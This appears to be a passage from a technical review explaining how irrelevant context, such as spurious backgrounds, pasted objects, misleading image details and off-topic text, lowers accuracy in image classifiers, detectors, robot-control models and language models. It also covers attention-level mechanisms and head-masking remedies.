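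Training lowers the classifier's loss, which for one image is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose for simplicity that the two kinds of bird are equally common. A classifier that ignores the image gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A classifier that looks only at the background can give the matching label a probability of 0.95, which lowers its average loss to

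$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.20.$$

A classifier that uses only the background, not the bird, removes more than two thirds of the loss. But if each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, this classifier is right only half the time. Its loss rises to about 1.52, more than double the loss from ignoring the image.

A classifier can make this error even when it recognises the bird. Suppose a waterbird's appearance favours "waterbird" by 9 to 1, while the land behind it favours "landbird" by 19 to 1, as in the training data. If the two clues are independent for each kind of bird, a classifier minimises its training loss by multiplying the odds. This gives "waterbird" odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% probability, so the classifier answers "landbird".

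Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 4,795 Waterbirds images and measured its accuracy on new images for each combination of bird (landbird or waterbird) and background (land or water). After one pass through the training images, accuracy in the worst group was 6.7%. The background may not be the only reason for the low accuracy, because the training set has about three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Its smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images.

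With much longer training, the classifier labelled every training image correctly, including those 56, but its accuracy on new images from the worst group was still only 60.0%. A large network can fit a few exceptions individually. They then contribute almost nothing to the loss, so further training does little to reduce the network's reliance on backgrounds. Average test accuracy was 97.3% because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data, and the exceptions make up only 5% of that data.

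### How benchmarks break the pairing

Testing whether a classifier relies on the background requires images in which the background does not predict the label. In the Waterbirds test set, for example, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues grouped the images by kind of bird and background, then trained a classifier to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, with a stronger penalty on large weights. Its worst-group accuracy was 84.6%, but the method requires someone to label the background of every training image.

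Waterbirds tests only one spurious feature, and a method that does well on it may not do well on other birds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group without changing the task. Most existing methods had notably lower worst-group accuracy after this change.

For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues had crowd workers take new photographs of objects with a phone app instead of using pasted objects. The workers varied the backgrounds, viewpoints and orientations. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the collection has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs commonly used to train and test classifiers. The best classifiers of the time performed about 40–45% worse on ObjectNet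 than on ImageNet.

This drop has several possible causes, because ObjectNet changes viewpoint and orientation as well as background. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) also criticises the original test for giving classifiers whole cluttered scenes, often with several objects in them. A classifier may then be marked wrong for correctly naming an object other than the labelled one. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) cites a finding by Borji that classifying the object in isolation removes much of the drop. Isolating an object removes both its background and its neighbours, so this result does not separate their effects.

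### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background by swapping it. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, to make a data set called ImageNet-9. Then they cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In the "Mixed-Same" version, the new background comes from another image of the same class, so an insect might appear on a different insect's leaf. In "Mixed-Rand", it comes from a random class and carries no information about the label. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions:

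$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

Both versions contain pasted objects, so rough edges and other traces of editing affect them about equally. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would mix these effects with the effect of the background. The results for ResNet-50 show how much this matters:

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet (%) | Trained on the nine classes (%) |
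|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap (points) | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Background only, object removed | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The classifier trained on all of ImageNet is 19.9 points less accurate on Mixed-Rand than on the original photographs, but the background gap accounts for only 6.0 of those points. For the classifier trained on the nine classes, the gap accounts for 14.3 of 20.7 points. This classifier also classifies 43.6% of images correctly from the background alone, compared with 11% for random guessing.

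Among the classifiers that Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6–14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13–22 points for those trained on the nine classes. The researchers could not fully explain why the two groups differed. Training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, more training images had no noticeable effect, and adversarial training with norm-bounded perturbations did not help.

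Tests with random backgrounds measure only the average effect. Xiao and colleagues searched for harmful backgrounds and found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. The most harmful insect background made a classifier label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

Training on Mixed-Rand images made the classifier rely less on backgrounds. It was 17.3 points more accurate on new Mixed-Rand images than a classifier trained on the original photographs, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contained the object. However, it was less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue. For about 35% of the images, the classifier trained on the original photographs labelled the original correctly but the Mixed-Rand version incorrectly. Some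 of those failures may come from the editing rather than the loss of the original background.

More accurate ImageNet classifiers were better at predicting the class from the background alone, but they were also better at classifying images with misleading backgrounds. Performance on misleading backgrounds improved faster, so the background gap tended to shrink as classifiers improved.

### Unlikely backgrounds in a 2026 test

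Recent results show that the problem persists. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how accuracy changes as the background becomes less related to the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated background, and pasted in objects from other photographs. They tested a sample of the roughly 14 million possible pairings of these backgrounds with 12,321 cut-out objects.

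To measure how unrelated two classes are, Bersch and colleagues used the classifiers themselves. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the lists for classes $i$ and $j$, the distance between the classes is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}.$$

Bersch and colleagues counted two classes as close if a classifier recognises them by similar features. They put each classifier's distances on a common scale, then averaged them over ten classifiers. For each background, they ranked the possible objects by their distance from the original object.

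All 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9–19 points between the most similar pairs and the most dissimilar. This included CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, so learning from text did not remove the reliance on backgrounds. However, CLIP dates from 2021, and the test does not cover the newest vision-language models.

Models could also sometimes identify an object from its background alone. With the object removed, six representative models still named its exact class 13.3% of the time on average, choosing from about a thousand classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one.

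The decline does not hold for every background or measure of distance. On some backgrounds, more often rooms and other human settings than natural scenes, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background. Measuring distance with a dictionary-like hierarchy of words also gave a different curve. A person's sense of which objects look out of place may therefore poorly predict which images a classifier will get wrong.

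Bersch and colleagues looked for the source of the errors in Vision Transformers, which divide an image into small patches. In the version they studied most closely, one summary vector collects information from all the patches and determines the answer. In some of the errors, many patches indicated the correct object, but the summary vector did not. The vector's measured closeness to the correct class fell from about 48% to 23% in the last layer. The correct class was still among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases.

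A rule that sometimes swaps the model's first and second choices corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, although Bersch and colleagues chose the rule's settings using the same images. This kind of rule cannot solve most of the problem, because the decline with distance came mainly from images where few patches had identified the object.

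### Extra objects and object detectors

Object detectors draw a box around each object in an image and name it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. In some positions, one of the best detectors of the time missed the elephant, and in another it labelled the elephant a chair. The elephant also changed the results for objects elsewhere in the room. The detector no longer found a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

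An elephant in a living room is unlikely, so Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to new places within the same photograph. This caused errors too. For example, a model labeled a cow's foot a "remote" when it was near a television.

To measure how often a pasted object changes a detector's output, researchers moved objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. At each position, they matched the detector's boxes with those from the unedited image and calculated their average overlap. They counted a position as affected if this score fell below a threshold. With a lenient threshold of 0.5, 20.6% of positions counted as affected. The figure fell to 6.7% for positions where the pasted object covered no more than a fifth of any other object, and to 4.5% where it covered none of them. Most of the effect therefore came from covering other objects, but a small part occurred without any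 overlap.

Pixels outside an object can change the label a detector gives it. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested a detector that labeled a partly visible cat as a zebra, and it still did so when they blanked out everything outside the cat's box. When they also blanked out everything in the box that was not cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Detectors use features from a rectangular region, which includes some background, and each feature can depend on pixels well beyond that region.

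Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest other causes. Pasted objects have unnaturally sharp edges, which were absent from the detector's training images. Detectors also discard a box if it overlaps too much with a more confident one. If a pasted object removes the confident box, the detector can keep the box it would otherwise have discarded, and this can in turn affect boxes further away.

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects the user describes in words. The study used an image generator to add objects to photographs of streets. Whether the detector missed an object depended more on the object's location than on what it was. Even when every added object was a robot, the misses clustered in certain parts of the street. The added objects were the targets in this test, so it did not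 measure how often an irrelevant object still makes a current detector miss another one.

### True but irrelevant details: Distract-Bench

Sun and colleagues designed Distract-Bench, a June 2026 benchmark, to test whether vision-language models use irrelevant details as evidence. The images and questions come from three existing benchmarks, mostly on maths and other subjects that require reasoning. Annotators added a detail by hand to 100 of the images. Each detail had to be meaningful, true and irrelevant to the answer, but it could suggest a wrong one.

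For the remaining images, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received three similar handmade examples and wrote an editing instruction. An image generator then drew the detail. The 506 images that passed the human check include charts, geometry figures, everyday scenes and medical images.

One question asks which group of kittens fits a description. The added detail is a red oval, labeled "Five Cats", around a group that has five cats but does not match the rest of the description. Another question shows the equation 2005 − 205 = 1300 + a butterfly, where the butterfly stands for 500. The edited image has "= 200 + 5" written below the 205, which may lead a model to answer 205.

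For Distract-Bench, GPT-5.5 was instructed to supply details that would lead to a specific wrong answer. Ordinary clutter may do less harm than these deliberately misleading details.

Sun and colleagues tested ten models. Five of them are reasoning models that other developers built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and one is the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B. Each can therefore be compared with a base model of the same design:

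| Model | Type | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with added detail (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Base | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| MMR1 | Reasoning, from Qwen2.5-VL | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 |
| MM-Eureka | Reasoning, from Qwen2.5-VL | 81.6 | 71.9 | 9.7 |
| R1-OneVision | Reasoning, from Qwen2.5-VL | 71.9 | 61.3 | 10.7 |
| Vision-R1 | Reasoning, from Qwen2.5-VL | 77.1 | 66.0 | 11.1 |
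| OpenVLThinker | Reasoning, from Qwen2.5-VL | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Base | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Reasoning version of Qwen3-VL | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 |

When details were added to the images, all six reasoning models lost more accuracy than their base models. OpenVLThinker was more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL on the clean images but less accurate on the edited ones. Of the models built from Qwen2.5-VL, only MMR1 remained more accurate than it on the edited images.

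The newer generations lost less than the older ones. Qwen2.5-VL dropped 6.3 points and Qwen3-VL dropped 1.2, while GPT-4o dropped 7.5 and GPT-5 dropped 3.6. Since GPT-5 dates from 2025, the results may overstate the problem for the strongest models of late 2026.

Some of these differences involve few images. Out of 506 questions, Qwen3-VL's drop corresponds to about 6 answers and its reasoning version's drop to about 20. All six comparisons point in the same direction, which is better evidence than any single pair, although five of them share a base model. These five reasoning models also differ in training data and methods, so the results do not show which part of their training made them more sensitive.

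### The contrast with blur and noise

Reasoning training made little difference to robustness to poor image quality. Sun and colleagues applied 20 kinds of image corruption to eight benchmarks with almost 15,000 questions in total. Qwen2.5-VL kept 85.9% of the accuracy it had on clean images, and the five reasoning models built from it kept between 83.2% and 86.3%. Qwen3-VL kept 87.8%, compared with 85.6% for its reasoning version. Base and reasoning models also tended to fail on the same corrupted images.

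These benchmarks contain different questions from Distract-Bench, but the contrast also appeared when Sun and colleagues corrupted Distract-Bench's own images. On questions that both models in a pair had answered correctly with the clean images, the reasoning models' accuracy was on average 0.3 points higher than their base models' when the images were corrupted, but 5.9 points lower when details were added.

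R1-OneVision, with a difference of 14.2 points, raises the second average considerably, but the average is still 4.2 points without it, so the contrast does not depend on one model. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reasoning model largely inherits its robustness to corruption from its base model, but that its robustness to irrelevant details can change during reasoning training.

### Distractors in the written reasoning

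Sun and colleagues also checked whether each model's written output mentioned the added detail. All ten models mentioned it more often in wrong answers than in right ones. GPT-5 did so in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, the figures were 67.7% and 32.2%.

In some outputs, the model clearly used the added detail as evidence. In one question about an angle in a regular hexagon, the edited figure has an added label of 30°. R1-OneVision and MM-Eureka took the label to mark different angles, but both answered 30°. Vision-R1 also discussed the 30° angle but answered 60°.

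The accuracy drops in the table are good evidence that the added details cause errors, because each model answered the same questions with and without them. How often the models mention those details is weaker evidence of how the errors happen. A question's difficulty could explain both the mention and the wrong answer, because a model may examine everything in the image when a question is hard, including the irrelevant detail, and then fail for another reason.

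Many of the wrong answers also probably have nothing to do with the added detail. GPT-5 was wrong on 18.4% of the clean images and 21.9% of the edited ones. Unless the edits also corrected many answers, it would have got most of the questions it missed on edited images wrong without the detail. Almost half of its wrong answers did not mention the detail, though the detail could still have influenced some of them, since a model's written reasoning may omit things that affected its answer.

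Sun and colleagues report that reasoning models give wrong answers that mention the added detail more often than their base models do. Such answers make up 11.1% of all outputs for Vision-R1, compared with 8.9% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL. But this share rises with a model's total number of errors, which explains Vision-R1's higher figure. Among wrong answers only, Vision-R1 mentioned the detail slightly less often than Qwen2.5-VL, at 32.6% compared with 33.8%.

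Researchers could get stronger evidence by deleting the sentence in the model's reasoning that mentions the detail, letting the model continue, and checking whether the answer changes. They could also count how often a wrong answer is the one the detail suggests, such as 205 in the butterfly question.

### Robots in scenes with added objects

Robot-control models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often make them by further training a vision-language model on recordings of robots. An irrelevant object can cause the robot to choose the wrong object or to fail at handling the right one.

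Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested both abilities in simulation. They extended SimplerEnv, a set of tasks whose scenes contain only the object to move and the place to put it. Their version, INT-ACT, has 50 tasks, six of which add irrelevant objects to a simpler scene. They recorded whether the robot's gripper came within 5 centimetres of the right object and whether the robot completed the task. They ran each task three times from each of 24 starting arrangements.

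The hardest of the six tasks was to put a carton of orange juice on a plate while an orange lay nearby. The table shows the average success rate for all six tasks and the results for the juice task alone. Fang and colleagues trained one version of the π0 model from its released weights and the other with only the BridgeV2 collection of robot recordings:

| Model | Success in six tasks, without → with added objects (%) | Success with juice, without → with orange (%) | Runs in which the robot moved a wrong object, with orange (%) |
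|---|---|---|---|
| π0, from released weights | 41.7 → 25.2 | 30.6 → 0.0 | 77.8 |
| π0, BridgeV2 only | 51.2 → 40.7 | 30.6 → 4.2 | 73.6 |
| Magma | 24.3 → 18.3 | 29.2 → 8.3 | 50.0 |
| SpatialVLA | 17.4 → 18.7 | 12.5 → 0.0 | 50.0 |

The averages in the table come from the results for individual tasks. The paper's summary lists a 25.2% success rate with added objects for both versions of π0, but the task results for the second version average 40.7%.

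The orange is a hard distractor because the instruction contains the word "orange". With the other added objects, the robots usually still approached the right target but did not always complete the task. When the task was to put a spoon on a towel, the first version of π0 reached the spoon in 97% of runs with added objects, about as often as without them, but its success rate fell from 46% to 17%. The model had apparently identified the spoon, so the added objects must have interfered with a later step. Part of this effect may be physical, since the researchers placed some objects to create clutter and block the view.

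The wording of an instruction can make an otherwise harmless object misleading. Fang and colleagues replaced "carrot" in the instruction with a description of it as a rabbit's favourite vegetable. With this change alone, the first version of π0 moved a wrong object in 3% of runs. When they also put a toy bunny in the scene, that rate rose to 51%, and the model did not complete the task in any run. Magma never moved a wrong object in the same test.

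π0's failure does not mean that the vision-language model inside it lacked the necessary knowledge. Fang and colleagues showed the same scene to PaliGemma, the model from which π0 was built, and asked about the object in words. PaliGemma identified the carrot. They suggest that training on robot recordings weakened this ability.

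## How irrelevant words reach the answer inside a language model

Accuracy tests show that irrelevant text changes answers, but not how. When a model's weights are public, researchers can record the calculations that lead to an answer, change one of them and see whether the answer improves.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. For each token of the input, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, here called the running representation. At first it encodes only the token itself, and each layer then adds to it. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers.

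In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the input. The layer's feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately and can add associated facts, such as facts about Germany at the word "Germany".

At a given position, an attention head calculates a score $s_j$ for every token $j$ up to that point. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

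$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head also computes a list of numbers, called a value, from each token and outputs the weighted average of these values. After the last layer, the model converts the representation at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

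Only attention heads move information between positions, so an irrelevant word earlier in the input can affect the answer only through them.

### Attention dilution

Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a relevant token scores 6 above each of $n$ equally irrelevant ones. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + n},$$

where $e^6$ is about 403. That gives 0.80 for 100 irrelevant tokens, 0.29 for 1,000 and 0.04 for 10,000. This loss of weight is called attention dilution.

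Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved a general version in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024). If a head's highest and lowest scores never differ by more than $\delta$, no token's weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, where $n$ is now the total number of tokens, and this limit falls towards zero as the input grows. They also proved that such a $\delta$ exists for every softmax head in an ordinary transformer, so attention must become diluted once the input is long enough.

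The proof does not show whether that length occurs in practice. Veličković and colleagues ran two Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code and found that the highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. A gap of 6 is therefore realistic but somewhat generous, since the gap between the highest score and a typical one would be smaller. The difference varied a lot between heads, reaching 14.8 in the smaller model. A token with that advantage over each of 10,000 others would keep more than 99% of the weight.

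Real irrelevant tokens also have unequal scores. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives a formula that allows for this. With $n$ irrelevant tokens, the relevant token's weight is

$$w_* = \frac{1}{1 + n\,\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $e^{s_j - s_*}$ over the irrelevant tokens and $s_*$ is the relevant token's score. An irrelevant token that scores as high as the relevant one takes as much weight as 403 tokens that score 6 lower. A few hard distractors can therefore take more weight than thousands of words of filler.

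The first hard distractors also do the most damage. If each scores as high as the evidence, the first lowers the evidence's weight from 1 to 1/2, while the tenth lowers it only from 1/10 to 1/11. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports a similar pattern in accuracy when the proportion of hard distractors in 128,000-token inputs was raised from 0 to 100%. On one set of questions, the first 10% caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's total drop in accuracy.

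A low weight on the relevant token does not always weaken a head's output. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can learn to cancel the values of irrelevant tokens, leaving a smaller version of the relevant value. The rescaling step that transformers normally include can then restore its size.

### How much dilution matters in practice

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer text and asked five small open models for the code. Neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered correctly at least 96% of the time with 32,000 tokens of filler. When the added text was instead made up of statements in the same form as the hidden one, accuracy was 11–21% in inputs of 8,000 tokens or more.

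Most of that loss came from added statements that contradicted the evidence by giving a different code for the river, which is not distraction as defined here. Accuracy was 97–100% on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without a contradiction. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, so the experiment does not show how much statements about other codes alone would reduce accuracy at that length.

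Liu also measured the attention weight from the question's final token to the evidence. The logarithm of this weight explained 35–58% of the variation in the models' loss, compared with 2–8% for the logarithm of length. In inputs without a contradiction, the logarithm of the weight explained only 2–10%. Attention weight therefore predicted the harm from contradictions much better than the small losses from other text.

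Dilution is easier to see when a model has to choose from a very large number of similar documents. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document that best answers a query. They trained it with 256 documents in the input and tested it with up to 10,000, many of them hard distractors. They also calculated how much of the attention output in layer 19, where the model settles on an answer, came from the right document:

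| Documents in the input | Right document's share of the layer's output | Queries for which at least one head in the layer scored the right document highest (%) | Queries answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98 | 95.8 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51 | 43.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33 | 18.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.2 |

The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so information from wrong documents had largely replaced information from the right one. With 5,000 documents, at least one attention head still scored the right document highest for a third of the queries, but the model answered fewer than a fifth correctly.

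Gollapudi and colleagues then tested two remedies. One multiplies every attention score by $s \log N$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $s$ is a constant that the model learns. If the right document scores $\Delta$ above a typical wrong one, its weight becomes roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + N^{\,1 - s\Delta}},$$

which does not shrink as $N$ grows, provided that $s\Delta$ is greater than 1. This raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. The other remedy lets the later layers use only the 256 documents with the highest attention scores, and it raised accuracy to 18.8%.

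These gains are good evidence that dilution caused much of the collapse, but it does not explain the whole loss. A conventional search model, which compares the query with each document separately, also fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, because the right document is harder to pick out among more similar ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test, but outside researchers cannot inspect its attention weights to see why.

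Another approach is to replace softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a function that gives a weight of exactly zero to any token that scores far enough below the highest-scoring one, so adding more such tokens takes no weight from the relevant ones. Neither this function nor scaling the scores removes a hard distractor that scores as high as the evidence.

### How an off-topic sentence affects "The capital of Germany is"

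A sentence of three words can change a model's answer, and dilution over thousands of tokens cannot explain that effect. Kukreja and colleagues studied this case in five open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. In their example, described earlier, placing an off-topic sentence about computers before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1 for one such sentence and by 2.3 for another.

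The average effects were mostly smaller. On factual prompts, irrelevant paragraphs of about 100 tokens lowered the correct token's score by 0.5 to 1.9, depending on the model. Short irrelevant sentences lowered it by 0.4 to 1.5 in four models but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. The drop levelled off at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, whereas simple dilution would keep lowering the score as the text grew.

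Kukreja and colleagues first checked whether the off-topic sentence erases what the model has retrieved about Germany. At the position of "Germany", the MLPs add information that favours words associated with that country. This information barely changed when the off-topic sentence came first. The MLPs also add associated information at the position of an irrelevant word such as "Computers", so the model processes both subjects in much the same way.

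Some attention heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the final position, where the model predicts the answer. When the researchers kept a head's attention weights fixed and replaced one word's value vector with another's, the head's output shifted towards the new word. Many heads copy a word when the text before it occurs again, but here 7–26% of the copying remained after the researchers removed that cue. They call this remaining copying parroting.

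Copying a word raises that word's score, but it does not by itself lower the score of "Berlin". When Kukreja and colleagues blocked eight copying heads from using the irrelevant text, the correct token's score rose by about 0.1 in Pythia-6.9B and changed by about 0.01 or less in the other models.

### Raising the wrong word and lowering the right one

A distractor can make an error more likely by raising the score of a wrong word, lowering the score of the right one, or both. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied the first effect, which they call contextual entrainment. Language models give a higher score to any token that has appeared in the prompt, even a random one. The token's probability may rise by a factor of 10 to 100, but it often remains low.

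This effect helps explain why related statements can be both useful and distracting. In Llama-3.1-8B, a statement about another country's capital raised the average score of the right capital from 19.5 to 20.7, but it raised the other capital's score much more, from 8.8 to 13.0. The right capital still ranked first, but its lead shrank from 10.8 to 7.7.

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues trained an on-off switch for each head to widen this lead while turning off as few heads as possible. For capital cities, they found 36 such heads out of the model's 1,024. With these heads off, the added statement barely changed the other capital's score. Accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by no more than about 3 percentage points.

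The second effect involves different heads. Kukreja and colleagues looked for heads that give weight to the irrelevant text and also contribute less to the correct token's score when that text is present. For each head $h$, they calculated an intrusion score over $N$ pairs of prompts with and without irrelevant text:

$$s_{\text{int}}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h^{(i)} \max\left(0,\; C_h^{(i,\text{clean})} - C_h^{(i,\text{irr})}\right).$$

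Here $a_h^{(i)}$ is the total weight that the head gives to the irrelevant text from the final position. $C_h^{(i,\text{clean})}$ and $C_h^{(i,\text{irr})}$ are the head's direct contributions to the correct token's score without and with that text. If a head gives the irrelevant text a weight of 0.3 and its contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.1, that pair adds $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$ to the sum. If its contribution rises, the pair adds nothing.

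The heads with the highest scores are the intrusion heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 are among the 36 heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. This lack of overlap is not unusual, because randomly chosen sets of these sizes would share less than one head on average.

Kukreja and colleagues split each intrusion head's output into the part that comes from the irrelevant text and the part that comes from everything else. The part from the irrelevant text mostly promoted the irrelevant words and had almost no direct effect on the correct token. The correct token lost support because the other part became weaker. So "Computers" reduces support for "Berlin" indirectly, by making the head pass on less of the information that favours "Berlin".

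Reduced attention to the question may explain the effect of irrelevant text in some models, but not in all. The attention weight on the words that express the relation, such as "capital", fell by 0.09 in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL, but by 0.01 or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama and Mistral, the weight on the irrelevant text came almost entirely from the marker at the start of the input, which contains no information about Germany. The largest loss of support in these two models came from the final position, whose representation earlier layers may already have changed.

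### What the interventions recover and what they cost

Restoring the answer by changing something inside the model is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation with attention weights. Kukreja and colleagues tried several changes of different sizes.

They first replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the model, at the final position, with the outputs from a run without the irrelevant text. In four models, this recovered 41–90% of the correct token's lost score. It also removed 45–87% of the gain from helpful context, since the replaced outputs carried that information too. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the change recovered none of the score lost to long irrelevant paragraphs and removed 33% of the gain from helpful context.

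Blocking the same heads from directly using the irrelevant text raised the correct token's score by at most 0.17. Most of the harm in the middle layers therefore does not come from the final position's direct attention to the irrelevant words.

A narrower change is to mask only the intrusion heads, so that they cannot use the context from the final position. Write a head's output as $P + U$, where $P$ comes from the context and $U$ from everything else, and let $a$ be the weight on the context. Softmax redistributes the blocked weight, so the new output is

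$$\frac{U}{1-a}.$$

With $a = 0.2$, for example, masking removes $P$ and multiplies the rest by 1.25. It needs no clean run for comparison.

For each model, the researchers used factual prompts to choose about ten heads, or 1% of the total. They left out heads that also retrieve answers from helpful context. They then masked the chosen heads and tested the models on two sets of maths problems with irrelevant additions, HotpotQA (questions that require two supporting passages) and PubMedQA (questions about medical abstracts). On average, masking recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. Masking the top 20 heads, including some that use helpful context, recovered only 30%.

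The average of 57% includes 63% for PubMedQA. A table in the paper's appendix, which compares all the interventions under the same conditions, gives 45% for that task and would lower the average to about 52%. Recovery also varied with the number of distractors. On HotpotQA, masking helped a lot with eight irrelevant paragraphs but very little with four:

| Model | Accuracy, clean (%) | Four irrelevant paragraphs, unmasked → masked (%) | Eight irrelevant paragraphs, unmasked → masked (%) |
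|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 44 → 44 | 18 → 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 40 → 42 | 24 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 50 → 46 | 22 → 52 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 32 → 36 | 18 → 38 |

Masking may also work on these tasks for a different reason than the one inferred from the short prompts. On the factual prompts, irrelevant text lowered the correct token's score in Llama-3.1-8B by 1.5 to 1.9, but masking ten heads raised it by less than 0.02. The large accuracy gains on HotpotQA must depend on something that is barely detectable on the factual prompts.

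When the context contained only helpful text, masking 20 intrusion heads that are not important for retrieval reduced the probability of the right answer by only about 1–2% in relative terms, compared with 7–17% for heads that specialise in retrieval. When the prompt contained both helpful and irrelevant text, masking the whole context lowered the right answer's probability in three of the five models. Masking only the irrelevant part avoids this problem, but, as with filtering, someone first has to identify that part.

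The largest change replaces the entire representation at the final position with its counterpart from a clean run, and repeats this for each token the model writes. It recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average, but it requires the clean input, which a user with a cluttered document does not have. It also reveals little about where the damage begins. In Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement occurs just before the last two of 32 layers, when the clean representation already contains most of what determines the next token.

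### Transfer between tasks and models

Kukreja and colleagues recalculated the intrusion scores for each task. In every model, at least nine of the ten heads selected on factual prompts were also selected on each of the other tasks. A developer could therefore find the heads once per model instead of once per task.

Heads that raise the score of words in the prompt also transfer, though less completely. Niu and colleagues found a different set for each type of fact and concluded that the heads were specific to the task. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) repeated the search in Llama-3.1-8B for 19 types of relation, such as countries and their capitals or wholes and their parts. A set of 80 heads found on a mixture of relations restored the right answer's lead over the distractor about as well as sets found for each relation separately. But a set found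 for one relation worked best on that relation and worst on unrelated ones, so some heads are shared across relations and others are more specific.

Instruction training changes which attention heads rank as intrusion heads more than a new task does. Only six of the ten intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B are also in the top ten of its instruction-trained version. On factual prompts, masking ten heads had almost no effect on the correct token's score in either version.

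In larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, Kukreja and colleagues found that replacing the final representation raised accuracy above the clean level, but they did not report head masking for these models. Their experiments also leave out multimodal models, multi-turn conversations and distractors chosen to mislead the model.

### Attention diversion

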